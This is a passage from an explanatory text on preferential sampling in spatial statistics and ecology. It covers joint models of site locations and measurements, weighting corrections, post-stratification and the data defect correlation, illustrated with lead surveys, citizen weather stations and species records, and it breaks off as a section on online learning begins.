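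If the broader condition holds and the parameters are distinct, then in every repetition maximum likelihood gives the same estimate whether or not the analyst models the selection process. The stated uncertainty is also the same if the analyst calculates it from how sharply the likelihood peaks for the observed data. The estimate can still be biased in small samples, because maximum likelihood itself can be, and ignoring the selection process does not change that bias.

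### Informative sampling

Survey statisticians call a sample informative when a unit's probability of selection is related to its response. Noel Cressie and Raymond Chambers, in another *Comment on Article by Ferreira and Gamerman*, treat informative sampling and preferential sampling as the same problem under different names. If an analyst lays a fine grid over the town, the grid points are the units, and in a preferential survey each point's chance of selection depends on the surface.

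Vedensky and colleagues agree that the two are closely related but point out differences. A survey draws from a finite list of people, households or businesses, whereas a map-maker samples from a continuous region, where the probability of selecting any single point is zero. The nearest equivalent to a selection probability is the density of sites around a point, which the analyst usually has to estimate.

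A sample can be informative and still ignorable. In the town, any garden can enter the sample in the first draw, but only contaminated ones can enter as follow-ups. Contaminated gardens are therefore twice as likely to be sampled, which makes the sample informative, yet the likelihood analysis gave 120 without using that fact. The reverse happened in Shirota's four-site example, where the sampling was preferential even though every site was equally likely to be chosen.

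Known selection probabilities allow a different correction. Giving each reading from a contaminated garden half the weight of one from a clean garden brings the average down to 120, without assuming anything about how neighbouring gardens are related. But these probabilities, which the likelihood analysis doesn't need, are not always available, even when the survey team followed its design exactly. In surveys that trace links between people, Handcock and Gile show that the chance of observing a particular pair can depend on the relationships of people nobody interviewed.

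Whether the choice of data can be ignored depends heavily on the method of analysis. *On the definition of an informative vs. an ignorable nuisance process* (Bonnéry and Sedransk, 2019) therefore proposes definitions of "informative" and "ignorable" that vary with the type of inference (Bayesian or frequentist) and its purpose (estimation, prediction or testing).

### The case for deliberate randomness

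Cressie and Chambers criticise Ferreira and Gamerman's design method because its inference "depends critically on the appropriateness of this model". The objection applies equally to the factorisation, because once the selection term drops out, the remaining integral consists entirely of modelling assumptions. Cressie and Chambers add that this dependence on the model is an obvious weakness in an environmental study that lawyers may later attack in court.

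They recommend that every design include some deliberate randomness. This guards against intentional or unintentional bias in the choice of sites and gives the analyst a sound basis for checking the fitted model. If the model is doubtful, the analyst can use design-based inference instead, which treats the lead levels as fixed and relies only on the known probabilities of the random draw.

The council drew the pairs for its first 30 readings by lot, so their simple average of 120 is a sound estimate whether or not neighbouring gardens are alike. An analyst who wrongly assumed independence and got 167 from all 36 readings could compare the two figures and see that something was wrong. The analyst could not make this comparison if the surveyor had picked every site by judgement.

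Some statisticians think this kind of objection does not justify rejecting models in general. *Bayes, buttressed by design-based ideas, is the best overarching paradigm* answers the argument that all models are wrong, and therefore all inferences from them are wrong, with "it's not that simple". The town example supports this answer. The mistaken assumption of independence does no harm when the model is applied to the 30 random readings alone, since the likelihood is p⁶(1 − p)²⁴ and the estimate is 120. The mistake matters only once the follow-up tests concentrate on contaminated pairs. A random sample can therefore make a wrong model harmless for some estimands, so randomness and modelling can be used together.

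Cressie and Chambers suggest a composite design, which places some sampling sites at random and the rest in places of special interest. They leave open how to divide the sites between the two. Random sites protect better against a wrong model, but well-chosen sites can be more informative if the model is right, and the council may not know before the survey whether it needs the protection or the information more.

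## Modelling the chosen locations and the measurements together

If the choice of sites depends on the hidden surface in ways that nobody recorded, an analyst cannot leave the selection term out of the likelihood. One remedy is to model the selection as well. Diggle and colleagues proposed the standard way to do this, the shared latent process model, in which one hidden surface drives both the measurements and the density of sampling locations. It has three parts:

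1. The surface S is a Gaussian process with mean 0 and variance σ², and the correlation between two places depends only on the distance between them.
2. Given S, the sites X follow a Poisson process with intensity λ(x) = exp(α + βS(x)).
3. Given S and X, each reading is normally distributed around μ + S(x) with variance τ², independently of the other readings.

A Poisson process scatters points at random. Its intensity is the expected number of points per unit area around each place, and the numbers of points in non-overlapping areas are independent. Here α sets the overall density of sites, and β sets how that density varies with the surface. With β at 0, a site is equally likely to fall anywhere. Sites are denser where the surface is high if β is positive, and where it is low if β is negative. Raising the surface by one unit multiplies the density by e^β, so with β at 2, sites are about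 7.4 times as dense where the surface is one unit higher.

The likelihood of the data is an integral over every surface that could have existed:

[X, Y] = ∫ [S] [X | S] [Y | S(X)] dS.

For each possible surface, the analyst multiplies the probability of that surface, the probability [X | S] that sites would fall where they did, and the probability of the readings. The integral adds up these products. Ordinary geostatistics leaves out [X | S], and the integral then has an exact formula because the remaining factors are Gaussian. *MCEM and SAEM Algorithms for Geostatistical Models under Preferential Sampling* (2021) notes that there is no closed form when [X | S] is included, so analysts have to approximate the integral. This is because [X | S] depends on the exponential of the surface everywhere in the region, including places nobody sampled.

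That dependence also makes empty areas informative. A Poisson process leaves an area empty with probability e^(−m), where m is the expected number of points there. Suppose the surveyor would place 3 sites on average in a district if its soil were contaminated, and 0.5 if it were clean. The district would stay empty 5 percent of the time if contaminated and 61 percent of the time if clean. An empty district is therefore about 12 times as likely if the soil is clean, so the joint model lowers the contamination it predicts there.

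### Telling preference apart from a high average

Suppose half of a town's possible sites have high lead readings of 400 and half have low readings of 50. The surveyor is three times as likely to pick a high site as a low one, so 75 percent of the sample is high. In a second town, 75 percent of the sites are high and the surveyor picks sites at random, so the sample is also 75 percent high. The two lists of readings look the same, but the true average is 225 in the first town and 312.5 in the second.

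The odds of a high reading equal the odds of a high site in the town multiplied by the surveyor's preference for high sites. Only the product, which is 3, can be estimated from the readings. They fit equally well with a third town in which 90 percent of the sites are high and the surveyor is a third as likely to pick any given high site as any given low one. So it is impossible to tell from the readings alone whether the surveyor prefers high or low sites, and taking more readings in the same way does not help.

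The Gaussian model has the same problem, because in a large region preference shifts the readings without changing their spread. With a variance of 1.5, readings centred on 7 fit a mean of 4 and β = 2 just as well as a mean of 7 and no preference.

The locations can distinguish the two towns if lead levels vary smoothly across the ground. Suppose each town covers 100 square kilometres, each surveyor takes 40 samples, and high-lead and low-lead ground form large patches. In the first town, 30 high readings lie on 50 square kilometres of high-lead ground and 10 low readings on the other 50, so the densities are 0.6 and 0.2 sites per square kilometre. In the second town, 30 high readings lie on 75 square kilometres and 10 low readings on 25, so the density is 0.4 on both. An analyst can detect this difference because neighbouring readings show which unsampled ground is probably high in lead.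 If lead levels varied at random from one garden to the next, the analyst could not tell how much high-lead ground there was.

This inference also needs an assumption about why sites cluster. The shared latent process model assumes that the surface is the only cause of uneven density. But a surveyor might take more samples in the east because the laboratory is there, and the east might happen to have more lead. *Inverse sampling intensity weighting for preferential sampling adjustment* points out that a single set of locations cannot distinguish a fixed, uneven intensity from a random one that happened to have the same shape. A region with many separate patches where the surface is high gives better evidence, because the coincidence would have to recur in each one.

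Recorded covariates can help. If the analyst adds distance from the laboratory to the exponent of the intensity, the model can attribute the eastern crowding to distance instead of lead. A random subsample helps more. Forty extra sites chosen at random would include about 20 high ones in the first town and 30 in the second, a gap of roughly three standard errors, and this comparison requires no assumption about smoothness or the surveyor's habits.

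Ferreira and Gamerman cite a more general result that Pati and colleagues published in 2011. Even if a Bayesian analyst starts with a prior that spreads belief evenly over all possible strengths of preference, the posterior is proper, meaning it is a valid probability distribution. The data therefore carry some information about the preference, as long as the model's form is right.

### The Galicia lead surveys

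Diggle and colleagues applied their model to the two surveys of lead in Galician moss. In 1997, the field researchers placed their 63 sites more densely where they expected lead levels to change sharply. The 132 sites in 2000 formed a near-regular grid, with gaps only where the researchers collected a different species of moss. The average reading fell from 4.72 to 2.15 micrograms per gram between the surveys. Diggle and colleagues analysed the natural logarithms of the readings, after replacing two extreme values from 2000 with that year's average.

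For the 1997 survey, the likelihood-ratio statistic, which is twice the difference in log-likelihood between the best fit of the full model and the best fit with β fixed at 0, was 27.7. This means the data were about a million times as probable under the full model's best fit. If β were really 0, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5 percent of the time. However, fixing β at 0 also makes sites equally likely to fall anywhere. The model has no term for clustering unrelated to lead, so such clustering could also raise the statistic.

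They then fitted both surveys together, treating the 2000 grid as non-preferential. The two years had separate means but shared the surface's variance, its correlation distance and the measurement error. A test did not reject these shared values (p = 0.102). The fit produced the β of −2.198 used in the milder simulation, with a standard error of 0.336. Because the model uses logarithms, this β implies that a place with twice as much lead as another had only about 22 percent of its density of sites.

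The negative sign of β was a surprise. The 1997 survey oversampled the north, which is more industrialised than the south, so one would expect the surveyors to have favoured places with high lead levels. The sign also depends on allowing the two years to have different means. With a single mean, the higher readings in 1997 would have made β positive.

The raw readings give the negative sign some support. On the log scale, the 47 northern sites averaged 1.38 and the 16 southern sites 1.62, or typical levels of about 4.0 and 5.1 micrograms per gram. The difference is about two standard errors if the readings are independent, but nearby readings usually aren't, so the evidence is modest.

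Allowing for the preference changed the 1997 map considerably. The highest predicted concentration rose from 5.98 to 7.65 micrograms per gram, and changes at individual places ranged from −0.72 to +3.69. The real sites were slightly more clustered than the model predicted, and a goodness-of-fit test gave p = 0.03.

With the 1997 data alone, the estimate of β was much less certain. Diggle and colleagues normally calculated standard errors from how sharply the likelihood curves around its peak, but here the estimated curvature in the direction of β was not clearly different from zero. The 2000 survey helped by giving more precise estimates of the variance and the correlation distance, but it could not serve as a random subsample of the 1997 surface because it measured lead in a different year.

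When β is this hard to estimate, they suggest using an informative prior or treating β as a sensitivity parameter. In the second approach, the analyst repeats the analysis for several plausible values of β and reports how much the result changes. For the readings centred on 7, the estimated mean would be 7 if β is 0, 5.5 if β is 1, and 4 if β is 2.

### The dispute over the calculation

Diggle and colleagues approximated the integral by Monte Carlo simulation, averaging over many random surfaces. They drew the surfaces from [S | Y], so each one already agreed with the readings. Averaging the probability of the data over surfaces drawn from [S] fails when measurement error is small, because such a surface almost never passes close to every reading. With draws from [S | Y], Bayes' rule simplifies the formula to the ordinary geostatistical likelihood multiplied by the average of [X | S] over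 the simulated surfaces.

Dinsdale and Salibian-Barrera (2019), in *Methods for preferential sampling in geostatistics*, object that such Monte Carlo estimates "may not be approximating the desired function". They argue that widely available numerical methods work better when the preferential sampling is moderately complex, and illustrate both points with the Galicia data. They use the Laplace approximation, which replaces the function inside the integral with a bell-shaped one centred on its peak. *Modelling ocean temperatures from bio-probes under preferential sampling* (2019) adds that other ways of writing the likelihood require drawing surfaces conditional on both the readings and the sites, which is generally intractable.

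The 2010 formula is exact if [S | Y] means the usual kriging distribution, with the sites held fixed, but the simplification fails if it means the distribution of the surface given the readings in the full joint model, where the sites are random too. Even an exact formula can perform badly, because surfaces drawn without regard to the site pattern may rarely fit it, and the few that do can then dominate the average. The figures of 27.7 and −2.198 come from this calculation and so need some caution, but the difference between the northern and southern readings does not depend on the calculation.

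The joint model's estimates can be unstable. *Inverse sampling intensity weighting for preferential sampling adjustment* later refitted it to the 1997 data alone, without taking logarithms, using a version of the Laplace approximation. Ordinary maximum likelihood put the mean at 5.15, while the joint model put it at 10.79, above the highest reading of 9.51. The result depended heavily on the prior for the correlation distance and on the starting value for the noise, and some runs predicted the same level of lead everywhere. For the 2000 grid, the two methods gave similar means, 2.24 and 2.27. As in the 2010 analysis, the joint model raised the predictions in the sparsely sampled south, but the size of the correction is doubtful.

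The joint model does better when its assumptions hold. In simulations with preferential sampling, *Exact Bayesian Inference for Geostatistical Models under Preferential Sampling* (2022) found that a model that ignored the preference overestimated the mean in every data set and predicted worse than the joint model. In a 2018 thesis with the same title as the 2019 paper, Dinsdale extended the approach to ocean temperatures recorded by sensors on elephant seals, which may choose where to swim partly by temperature. In his simulations, the joint model predicted more reliably than standard methods when sampling was preferential and about as well when it was not.

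### Weighting by the density of sites

Inverse sampling intensity weighting avoids the joint model. The analyst estimates the density of sites around each reading, usually by smoothing the map of sites, and gives the reading an importance weight of one over that density. In the first town, the density was 0.6 around the high readings and 0.2 around the low ones, so each low reading counts three times as much as a high one. The 10 low readings therefore have the same total weight as the 30 high ones, and the weighted average is 225, the true value.

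Spatial readings are correlated, so a full analysis needs more than a weighted average. The most successful version in *Inverse sampling intensity weighting for preferential sampling adjustment* approximates the likelihood as a product of factors, one per reading, where each factor depends on at most 20 nearby readings. The analyst weights the factors, estimates the mean and covariance, and uses these estimates for ordinary kriging.

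The table gives the average root mean square prediction error over 500 simulated surfaces, each with long-range correlation and 100 sites. In the first row, the sites follow the exponential rule that the joint model assumes. In the second row, the sites form tight clusters around randomly placed points, with more sites in clusters centred where the surface is high, so the joint model is misspecified.

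| Site pattern | Ordinary kriging | Joint model | Weights from true density | Weights from estimated density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential rule | 0.785 | 0.553 | 0.656 | 0.714 |
| Tight clusters | 0.822 | 0.749 | 0.694 | 0.752 |

The joint model was clearly best when its assumption about the sites was right. When that assumption was wrong, weighting by the true density did better than the joint model, and weighting by an estimated density did about as well. Map-makers rarely know the true density, so the last column gives the more realistic results for weighting.

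These weights improve the map but not the parameter estimates. Across all the simulations, weighting by the true density gave an estimated mean about 26 percent too low and a correlation distance that was, on average, more than 90 times too large, yet its predictions were among the best, for reasons that are still unclear. The method is therefore a poor choice for estimating the regional mean, and it has no reliable measure of uncertainty. Isolated sites can also receive very large weights, which the analyst has to cap. Weighting cannot make up for missing data from areas the surveyor never visits, where overlap fails because not every case has some chance of being picked.

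### Correcting only the intercept

Lu and colleagues proved in November 2025 that only the intercept is biased in a large region. They also show that an analyst can correct the intercept by estimating its error, which is the covariance between the surface and the log density of sites at the same place, and subtracting it.

The correction uses the covariance between the surface and the log density at the same place. To estimate it, the analyst subtracts the fitted regression and averages the remaining values at sites that have another site a distance r away. This average estimates the covariance between the surface at one place and the log density a distance r away. The analyst then uses the averages at the shortest available distances to estimate the covariance at distance zero.

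This method allows any relationship between the log density and the surface that weakens with distance, provided both are Gaussian, whereas the 2010 model requires the log density to be proportional to the surface. The theorem does not apply to the town with only high and low sites, because the preference there reduced the standard deviation of the readings from 175 to about 152 as well as raising their average.

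The new method took under 2 seconds per data set, compared with about 12 minutes for the joint model. In the simulation where ordinary maximum likelihood estimated a true mean of 1 as 1.39, the joint model's estimates averaged 0.96 and the new method's averaged 1.06. But the new method's estimates were more variable. When the correlation distance doubled on the same small square, their total error was larger than that of uncorrected maximum likelihood, despite their smaller bias. On larger regions, the new method had the smaller total error.

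Lu and colleagues also tested cases where the log density of the chosen locations was not proportional to the surface, which violates the joint model's assumption. The joint model still estimated the intercept better, at 1.07 compared with 1.21, but it did worse on the variance and correlation distance. Correcting the intercept does not by itself add the information in blank areas to the map.

### When the joint model is wrong

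*Robust Bayesian Inference for Unnormalized Models with Mixed-Domain Data* (Wang, Pati and Bhattacharya, 2026) keeps a joint model but makes it less sensitive to errors in its assumptions. In its model, the expected reading at a place is η + aξ, where ξ is the log density of sites, up to a constant, and η is a separate surface. Setting a to 0 removes the preference but still lets sites cluster for other reasons, which the 2010 model does not allow.

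One method replaces the likelihood with score matching, which compares the slopes of the model's log density with those of the data's log density. The formula for the site density contains an integral over the whole region that is hard to compute, but this integral is the same at every location, so its slope is zero and it drops out. The analyst then judges each set of parameter values by how much the observed data must be reweighted to satisfy the resulting equations.

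In the simulation, the readings had heavier tails than the bell curve the model assumed. With 250 sites, the average bias of the predicted surface was 0.229 for a standard Bayesian fit and 0.153 for the robust method. With 400 sites, the figures were 0.227 and 0.153, so the extra data barely changed the bias of either method. The model used the correct rule for how sites were chosen, so the simulation does not show how the robust method performs when the analyst gets that rule wrong.

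Wang and colleagues also analysed summer ozone readings from 631 monitors in the eastern United States. They estimated a at 3.48, with a 95 percent interval from 0.41 to 6.86, which suggests that monitors are denser where ozone is high. They prove that such intervals have the right coverage even when the model is misspecified, but the theorem assumes independent observations and no bounded map region, so it does not directly cover this application.

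### Citizen weather stations

Kim, Calhoun and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping urban heat from citizen-collected data*, tested corrections for preferential sampling against separate measurements. They used about 10,000 weather stations that North Carolina residents had installed. Stations are more common in wealthier neighbourhoods, which tend to be cooler, so an uncorrected map may underestimate heat in poorer ones.

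The first method is a shared latent process model adapted to census areas. The expected number of stations in an area is its population multiplied by exp(α + βS), and the temperature depends on the same S. To handle a whole state, the method summarises the Gaussian process by its values at 800 representative points, which cuts the fitting time to 2 or 3 minutes. The second method first estimates the density of stations and then lets the covariance of the temperature model depend on that density.

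They compared the predictions with maps from a federal heat-mapping campaign in four cities. The table gives the average correlation with those maps, with and without each correction.

| Time of day | Joint model: without | Joint model: with | Two-stage: without | Two-stage: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Afternoon | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Evening | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

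The paper's abstract reports the afternoon improvement from 0.26 to 0.43. Over all three times of day, however, the average correlation was 0.37 with the joint correction and 0.38 without it. The results also varied greatly between cities. For evening temperatures by census tract, the correlation rose from 0.09 to 0.49 in Durham but fell from 0.75 to 0.20 in Charlotte. The two-stage method gave more consistent results but little improvement.

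The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the campaign's maps are themselves predictions from machine-learning models, which its organisers fitted to readings from cars and bicycles. Second, adding the same number of degrees to every prediction leaves the correlation unchanged, so correlation cannot detect an error in the overall level, which is where the theory of Lu and colleagues predicts the bias. In Durham, the joint correction raised the average evening estimate from 27.07 to 27.86 °C, and the correlations cannot show whether this made the estimate more accurate.

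Kim and colleagues also found that the link between income and station density varied widely between counties, but their joint model uses a single β for the whole state. That could make the correction too strong in some cities and too weak in others. They propose letting the correction vary in strength from place to place but leave this for future work.

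## Corrections in ecology: habitat, observer effort and survey design

Ecologists often use records from whale watchers, birdwatchers and fishing crews, who go where they expect to find animals. Pennino, Paradinas and colleagues (2018), in *Accounting for preferential sampling in species distribution models*, explain that researchers rely on such records because planned surveys of large areas are expensive. The observations come mostly from places with many animals, much as the surveyor's soil samples came from gardens with sickly plants.

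Observers also go where access is easy, which can have the opposite effect. *Descriptive inference using large, unrepresentative nonprobability samples*, by Boyd, Stewart and Pescott, points out that volunteers may favour built-up areas, where habitat is generally poor, and so make a species look rarer than it is.

### Why recorded absences matter

Suppose a bird lives in half the squares of a lowland region and half the squares of a hilly region of the same size. Observers who don't know where the bird lives visit 180 lowland squares and 20 hill squares. They find it in 90 lowland squares and 10 hill squares. If they also record the squares where they did not find it, an analyst can see that they found the bird on half the visits in each region. If they record only presences, as museum collections and many phone apps do, the analyst has nine times as many records from the lowlands and cannot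 tell whether the birds or the observers prefer the lowlands.

Ecologists call this sample selection bias in presence-only data. It can occur even when the sampling is not preferential. In this example, the observers' choices within each region had nothing to do with the bird. Preferential sampling is a separate problem, and recording absences does not solve it. If observers visit only hill squares where a friend has already seen the bird, they find it on all 20 visits, and the analyst concludes that it lives everywhere in the hills.

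Phillips, Dudík and colleagues (2009), in *Sample selection bias and presence-only distribution models*, simulated the first problem with an artificial species in Ontario. They made sampling up to 100 times denser in the south than in the north and fitted the same machine-learning method with and without absence records. The map fitted with absences stayed highly correlated with the true probability of presence even under the strongest bias, but when absences were left out, the correlation fell quickly as the bias grew. The good result with absences depends on two conditions. The first is overlap, which held because every part of the region had some chance of being visited. The second is that, given the environment, visits are independent of whether the species is present. Preferential sampling violates this second condition.

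### Joint models for animal counts

Conn, Thorson and Johnson (2017), in *Confronting preferential sampling when analysing population distributions*, adapted the shared latent process model, which earlier work had developed for Gaussian readings, to counts of animals in grid cells. Their model has two linked equations for each cell:

log(expected number of animals) = baseline + habitat effects + δ

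log-odds(someone surveys the cell) = baseline + habitat effects + η + bδ

The term δ is a spatially correlated random effect for variation in abundance that the habitat covariates do not explain. The term η lets surveyed cells cluster for reasons unrelated to the animals. The multiplier b measures how strongly surveys favor cells with high δ. If δ doubles the expected number of animals in a cell, it multiplies the odds of a survey there by 2 when b is 1 and by 32 when b is 5. Setting b to 0 gives the ordinary model.

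Conn and colleagues simulated 500 landscapes of 625 cells each and surveyed 50 cells per landscape. They gave both models the habitat covariate that had helped generate the animals, then compared the estimates of total abundance. At b = 1, the median bias was 40 percent for the ordinary model and 5 percent for the joint one. At b = 5, both models failed badly, and the ordinary one was worse. When there was no preference, neither model had any median bias, but the joint model's estimates varied more and were more likely to be far too high.

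They then analysed counts of bearded seals from flights over the eastern Bering Sea in April 2012. The seals are densest in the north of the study area, where Nome, one of the survey's main airports, is located, so the flights could oversample seals even if nobody planned it. Ignoring preference raised the abundance estimate by 49 percent without habitat covariates, but by 19 percent with covariates for sea ice and distance from the southern ice edge. Habitat explained part of the link between seals and flights, which left less for b to explain.

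The data did not show whether the remaining preference was real. AIC, a score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, strongly favoured the habitat covariates but gave about equal support to models with and without preference. Conn and colleagues therefore averaged the two. Compared with the model without preference, averaging lowered the estimate by 7.5 percent, to about 54,900 seals before correction for animals the observers missed, and raised the standard error by 79 percent. They also tried to let the preference vary across the map, but could not estimate it reliably.

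They conclude that survey planners should use random or systematic placement where possible, to reduce the need for "model-based triage" afterwards. This is compatible with the standard advice to put more effort where animals are dense, because a planner who follows that advice sets the effort for each area in advance, and an analyst can then allow for it. Effort that people allocate by judgement during the survey is much harder to reconstruct.

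Gelfand and Shirota build a similar link for presence/absence records by treating a species as present wherever a hidden surface is above zero. They judge whether the link is worth including by how well the model predicts observations it was not fitted to. This test is more convincing when those observations come from a separate survey, because sites from the same survey were chosen with the same preference.

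Pennino and colleagues used a shared latent process model to map blue and red shrimp in the Gulf of Alicante, Spain, from 77 hauls by nine commercial trawlers. They compared the map with a separate scientific trawl survey that samples at random. The correlation with the survey was 0.47 for this model and 0.22 for the ordinary one. This is better evidence than a simulation, although the survey took few samples in the area, and only in spring and early summer. Like the comparison of urban heat maps, this one cannot detect an error in the overall level.

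In the fishery study, the effects of depth and the hidden surface were also hard to separate because both explained much the same pattern in where the boats fished. The model that shared both with the fishing locations did not converge, so Pennino and colleagues settled on a version that shared only the hidden surface and left depth out. In their simulations, ignoring the preference mainly produced overestimates where animals were scarce.

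The same error occurs when observers sample more at some times than others. In one simulation in *Dynamic Population Models with Temporal Preferential Sampling to Infer Phenology* (2022), observers went out mostly in summer, when the species was abundant. The ordinary model overestimated abundance in the rest of the year, while a model that linked the observation days to abundance was much more accurate.

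### Using other species to measure observer effort

Analysts of presence-only data usually compare the records with background points, a sample of the environments in the region. If they choose these points at random, the comparison reflects both where the species lives and where observers look. Phillips and colleagues instead use the places where people recorded any species in a target group, which contains species that the same kind of observer finds by the same methods. If observers made 1,800 bird records in the lowlands and 200 in the hills, a species with 90 lowland and 10 hill records accounts for 5 percent of the records in each area, so its apparent preference for lowlands disappears.

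Even without observer bias, such a comparison cannot give the probability that the species is present. When the model separates presence records from random background points, the quantity it estimates is

1 / (1 + r/q),

where q is the probability of presence in a given environment and r depends on the mix of points and on how common the species is overall. This quantity rises with q, so it ranks places correctly, but presence-only data do not determine r. Phillips and colleagues prove that the same formula holds, with a different constant, when the records and the background share the same observer bias. The proof requires effort and presence to be independent given the covariates. They give the example of a plant that thrives on disturbed ground near roads. Observers are common there too, so the condition fails unless the model includes disturbance.

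The test of target-group background used 226 species from six regions, with independent surveys that recorded both presence and absence. Performance was measured by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random presence site above a random absence site, so guessing gives 0.5. Target-group background raised the average AUC of each of the four modelling methods by 0.027 to 0.038, about as much as choosing a better modelling method did. The gain was greatest where the records were most biased. For the golden-crowned kinglet, a widespread bird in Ontario, one method's AUC rose from 0.34 to 0.84.

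The choice of test data mattered as much as the correction. Phillips and colleagues scored one of the methods by comparing presences at the test sites with random points instead of recorded absences. Its AUC was then 0.82 with random background and 0.72 with target-group background. The target-group map was better but scored lower because the test sites were concentrated in the same places as the training records, so a model could score well by predicting where observers go.

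Milanesi, Mori and Menchetti (2020), in *Observer‐oriented approach improves species distribution models from citizen science data*, narrow the comparison to the people who recorded the target species. They treat those people's records of other plants and animals as likely absences, and add the numbers of observers, observations and observation days as covariates. AUC rose for all 15 Italian mammals they studied, including from 0.64 to 0.77 for the red fox. But they tested on held-out citizen records, and as the reversal in the earlier study shows, a higher score on such data may not mean a more accurate map.

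The target group can introduce a bias of its own. Botella, Joly and colleagues (2020) show in *Bias in presence-only niche models related to sampling effort and species niches* that a model with random background points estimates the density of the species multiplied by observer effort. When every record in the target group serves as a background point, the model estimates the density of the species divided by the combined density of the group. This removes the effect of observer effort but leaves a bias from the group's own habitat preference.

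In the bird example, suppose the group is twice as common in the lowlands as in the hills. Observers might make 1,800 records of the group in the lowlands and 100 in the hills. The bird makes up 5 percent of the lowland records and 10 percent of the hill records, so it looks twice as common in the hills even though it is equally common in both. Botella and colleagues find that the error is worse for species with broad habitats and for species that live at the edge of the group's range. They advise choosing a group whose members are together abundant in as many environments as possible. *Modelling the distribution of the tick Ixodes ricinus in England and Wales* combines random background points with reports of other tick species.

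### Modelling the observers directly

An analyst who knows where the animals go can estimate the observers' habits without relying on other species. Cretois, Simmonds and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and correcting spatial bias in opportunistic citizen science data*, compared citizen records of moose, roe deer and wild reindeer in Norway with positions from tracking collars. On average, citizens recorded moose 3.7 kilometres from the nearest settlement, while the collared moose were 6.8 kilometres away.

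Cretois and colleagues fitted a model that predicts whether a record came from a citizen or a collar, using roads, settlements, paths, forest cover and, for moose and roe deer, human population. They then drew background points mainly from places where the model predicted citizen sightings. The table gives the correlation between each habitat map and the map made from collar data.

| Species | Without observer model | With observer model |
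|---|---|---|
| Moose | −0.42 | 0.47 |
| Wild reindeer | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| Roe deer | 0.65 | About the same |

The uncorrected moose map tended to mark good habitat as bad, which made it worse than no map. However, the collar data were used both to build the observer model and to judge the result, so the test favours the correction. The correction also brought the estimated effects of altitude and farmland no closer to those from the collars, and in some cases moved them further away. Collars are expensive, and a researcher who has them for a species in an area may need citizen records there less. Preliminary work by the same team suggests that collar data from another species with similar habits could partly substitute for collar data on the species being studied.

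### Post-stratification and the data defect correlation

The council averaged the town's two zones separately and weighted the averages by the zones' true proportions. This method, called post-stratification, removes the bias if selection within each zone, or stratum, is unrelated to the quantity being estimated.

A formula that the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published in 2018 shows how little correlation it takes to cause a large error. As *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) sets it out,

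sample average − population average = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ.

Here N is the population size, n is the sample size and σ is the quantity's standard deviation in the population. The data defect correlation, ρ, is the correlation between that quantity and an indicator that equals 1 for sampled cases and 0 for the rest. The formula is an exact identity and requires no modelling assumptions.

In the town, σ is 140, and with 40 of 10,000 gardens sampled the square root is about 15.8. The surveyor who took 30 samples near the smelter got an average 192.5 too high, so ρ was 192.5 / (15.8 × 140), or about 0.087. A simple random sample typically has a ρ of about 1/√N in size, or 0.01 here, with a sign that varies by chance. The surveyor's ρ was almost nine times that size, though many researchers would dismiss a correlation of 0.087 as small.

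Boyd and colleagues applied Meng's formula to heather in Great Britain, whose true distribution they approximated from satellite maps and botanical records. Volunteers had surveyed about 99,000 one-kilometre squares between 1987 and 1999, or 43 percent of the total. The data defect correlation was −0.115 because heather was less common in the squares they visited than in the rest. By the formula, the resulting error is as large as that typical of a random sample of fewer than 60 squares.

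They then tried six adjustments, including post-stratification by elevation and by whether a square contained protected land. In both this period and a later one (2010 to 2019), nearly every adjustment brought the estimated share of occupied squares closer to the truth. But in the later period, none of the 95 percent intervals contained the true value, and no method came close to the true decline of 4.7 percentage points between the periods. After accounting for elevation and protected land, the remaining correlations were −0.018 and 0.035, many times larger in magnitude than the 0.002 or so expected of a random sample.

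The choice of covariates mattered more than the choice of method. When Boyd and colleagues adjusted for a wider set of covariates in an earlier version of the study, most of their estimates for the later period were worse than the raw average. They recommend using covariates that plausibly cause both the visits and the species' presence, and warn against adding every variable that correlates with both.

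The data defect correlation is mainly useful for understanding errors after the fact, because calculating it requires the true average or a good independent estimate of it, not just the sample. *Big data, big problems* (2021) adds that the correlation does not account for sources of survey error other than sampling bias, and that a change in its value need not mean the sampling has become more biased. The correlation also does not show whether a survey is good enough for tracking trends, which may be possible even when the survey's estimate of the level is wrong.

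### Sending surveyors to under-visited areas

While monitoring continues, its organisers can change which data they collect as well as how they analyse them. In January 2025, *Adaptive sampling for ecological monitoring using biased data* proposed a simple rule for choosing new sites. The organisers divide the country into environmental zones and compare the number of sites in each with the number expected from a random sample of the same total size. They add the next site in the zone with the largest shortfall, measured in standard deviations, then update the counts and repeat. The rule uses only the number of sites in each zone, not what people found there, so it does not itself create a preference for places with more of a species.

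The paper tests the rule on the UK's National Plant Monitoring Scheme, in which volunteers visit one-kilometre squares. Between 2015 and 2023, one upland zone in Scotland had 53 sites when a random sample would have had about 142, while the English uplands had 106 instead of 75. The test simulates adding 600 sites to the 2019 sample and estimates the share of squares in Great Britain that contain heather, which is 0.27.

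| Starting sites | Where new sites go | Estimate | At the start | After 600 new sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers' sites | Anywhere, at random | Simple average | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Volunteers' sites | Under-visited zones | Post-stratified | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Random sites within each zone | Under-visited zones | Post-stratified | 0.25 | 0.27 |

Post-stratification initially made the estimate from the volunteers' data worse, raising it from 0.33 to 0.41. The raw average contained two errors that partly cancelled. Volunteers visited too few sites in the Scottish uplands, where heather is common, but within every zone they favoured squares that contained it. Weighting the zones corrected only the first error. The new random sites reduced the second, but even 600 of them did not remove it. When the starting sites were also random within each zone, the method worked as intended.

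The scheme's organisers had chosen the available squares by a weighted random draw, but much of the unevenness came from which squares volunteers took up. New sites could bring back the same bias if, for example, landowners refuse access to some of them.

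## Online learning: outcomes seen only for the action taken

In online learning, a system takes an action on each case as it arrives and updates itself with the result. It sees only the result of the action it took. As *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) notes, a lender must make a loan to find out whether the applicant repays, and an employer must hire a candidate to see their work. How well an analyst can correct the resulting errors depends largely on whether the system logged the probabilities with which it chose its actions.

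### A coin tossed once or twice

An experimenter tosses a fair coin, scoring 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and tosses it again only if the first toss was heads. The experimenter then averages the scores. The likelihood column gives the probability of each record for a coin that lands heads with probability p.

| Record | Chance with a fair coin | Average score | Likelihood | Bayesian estimate of p |
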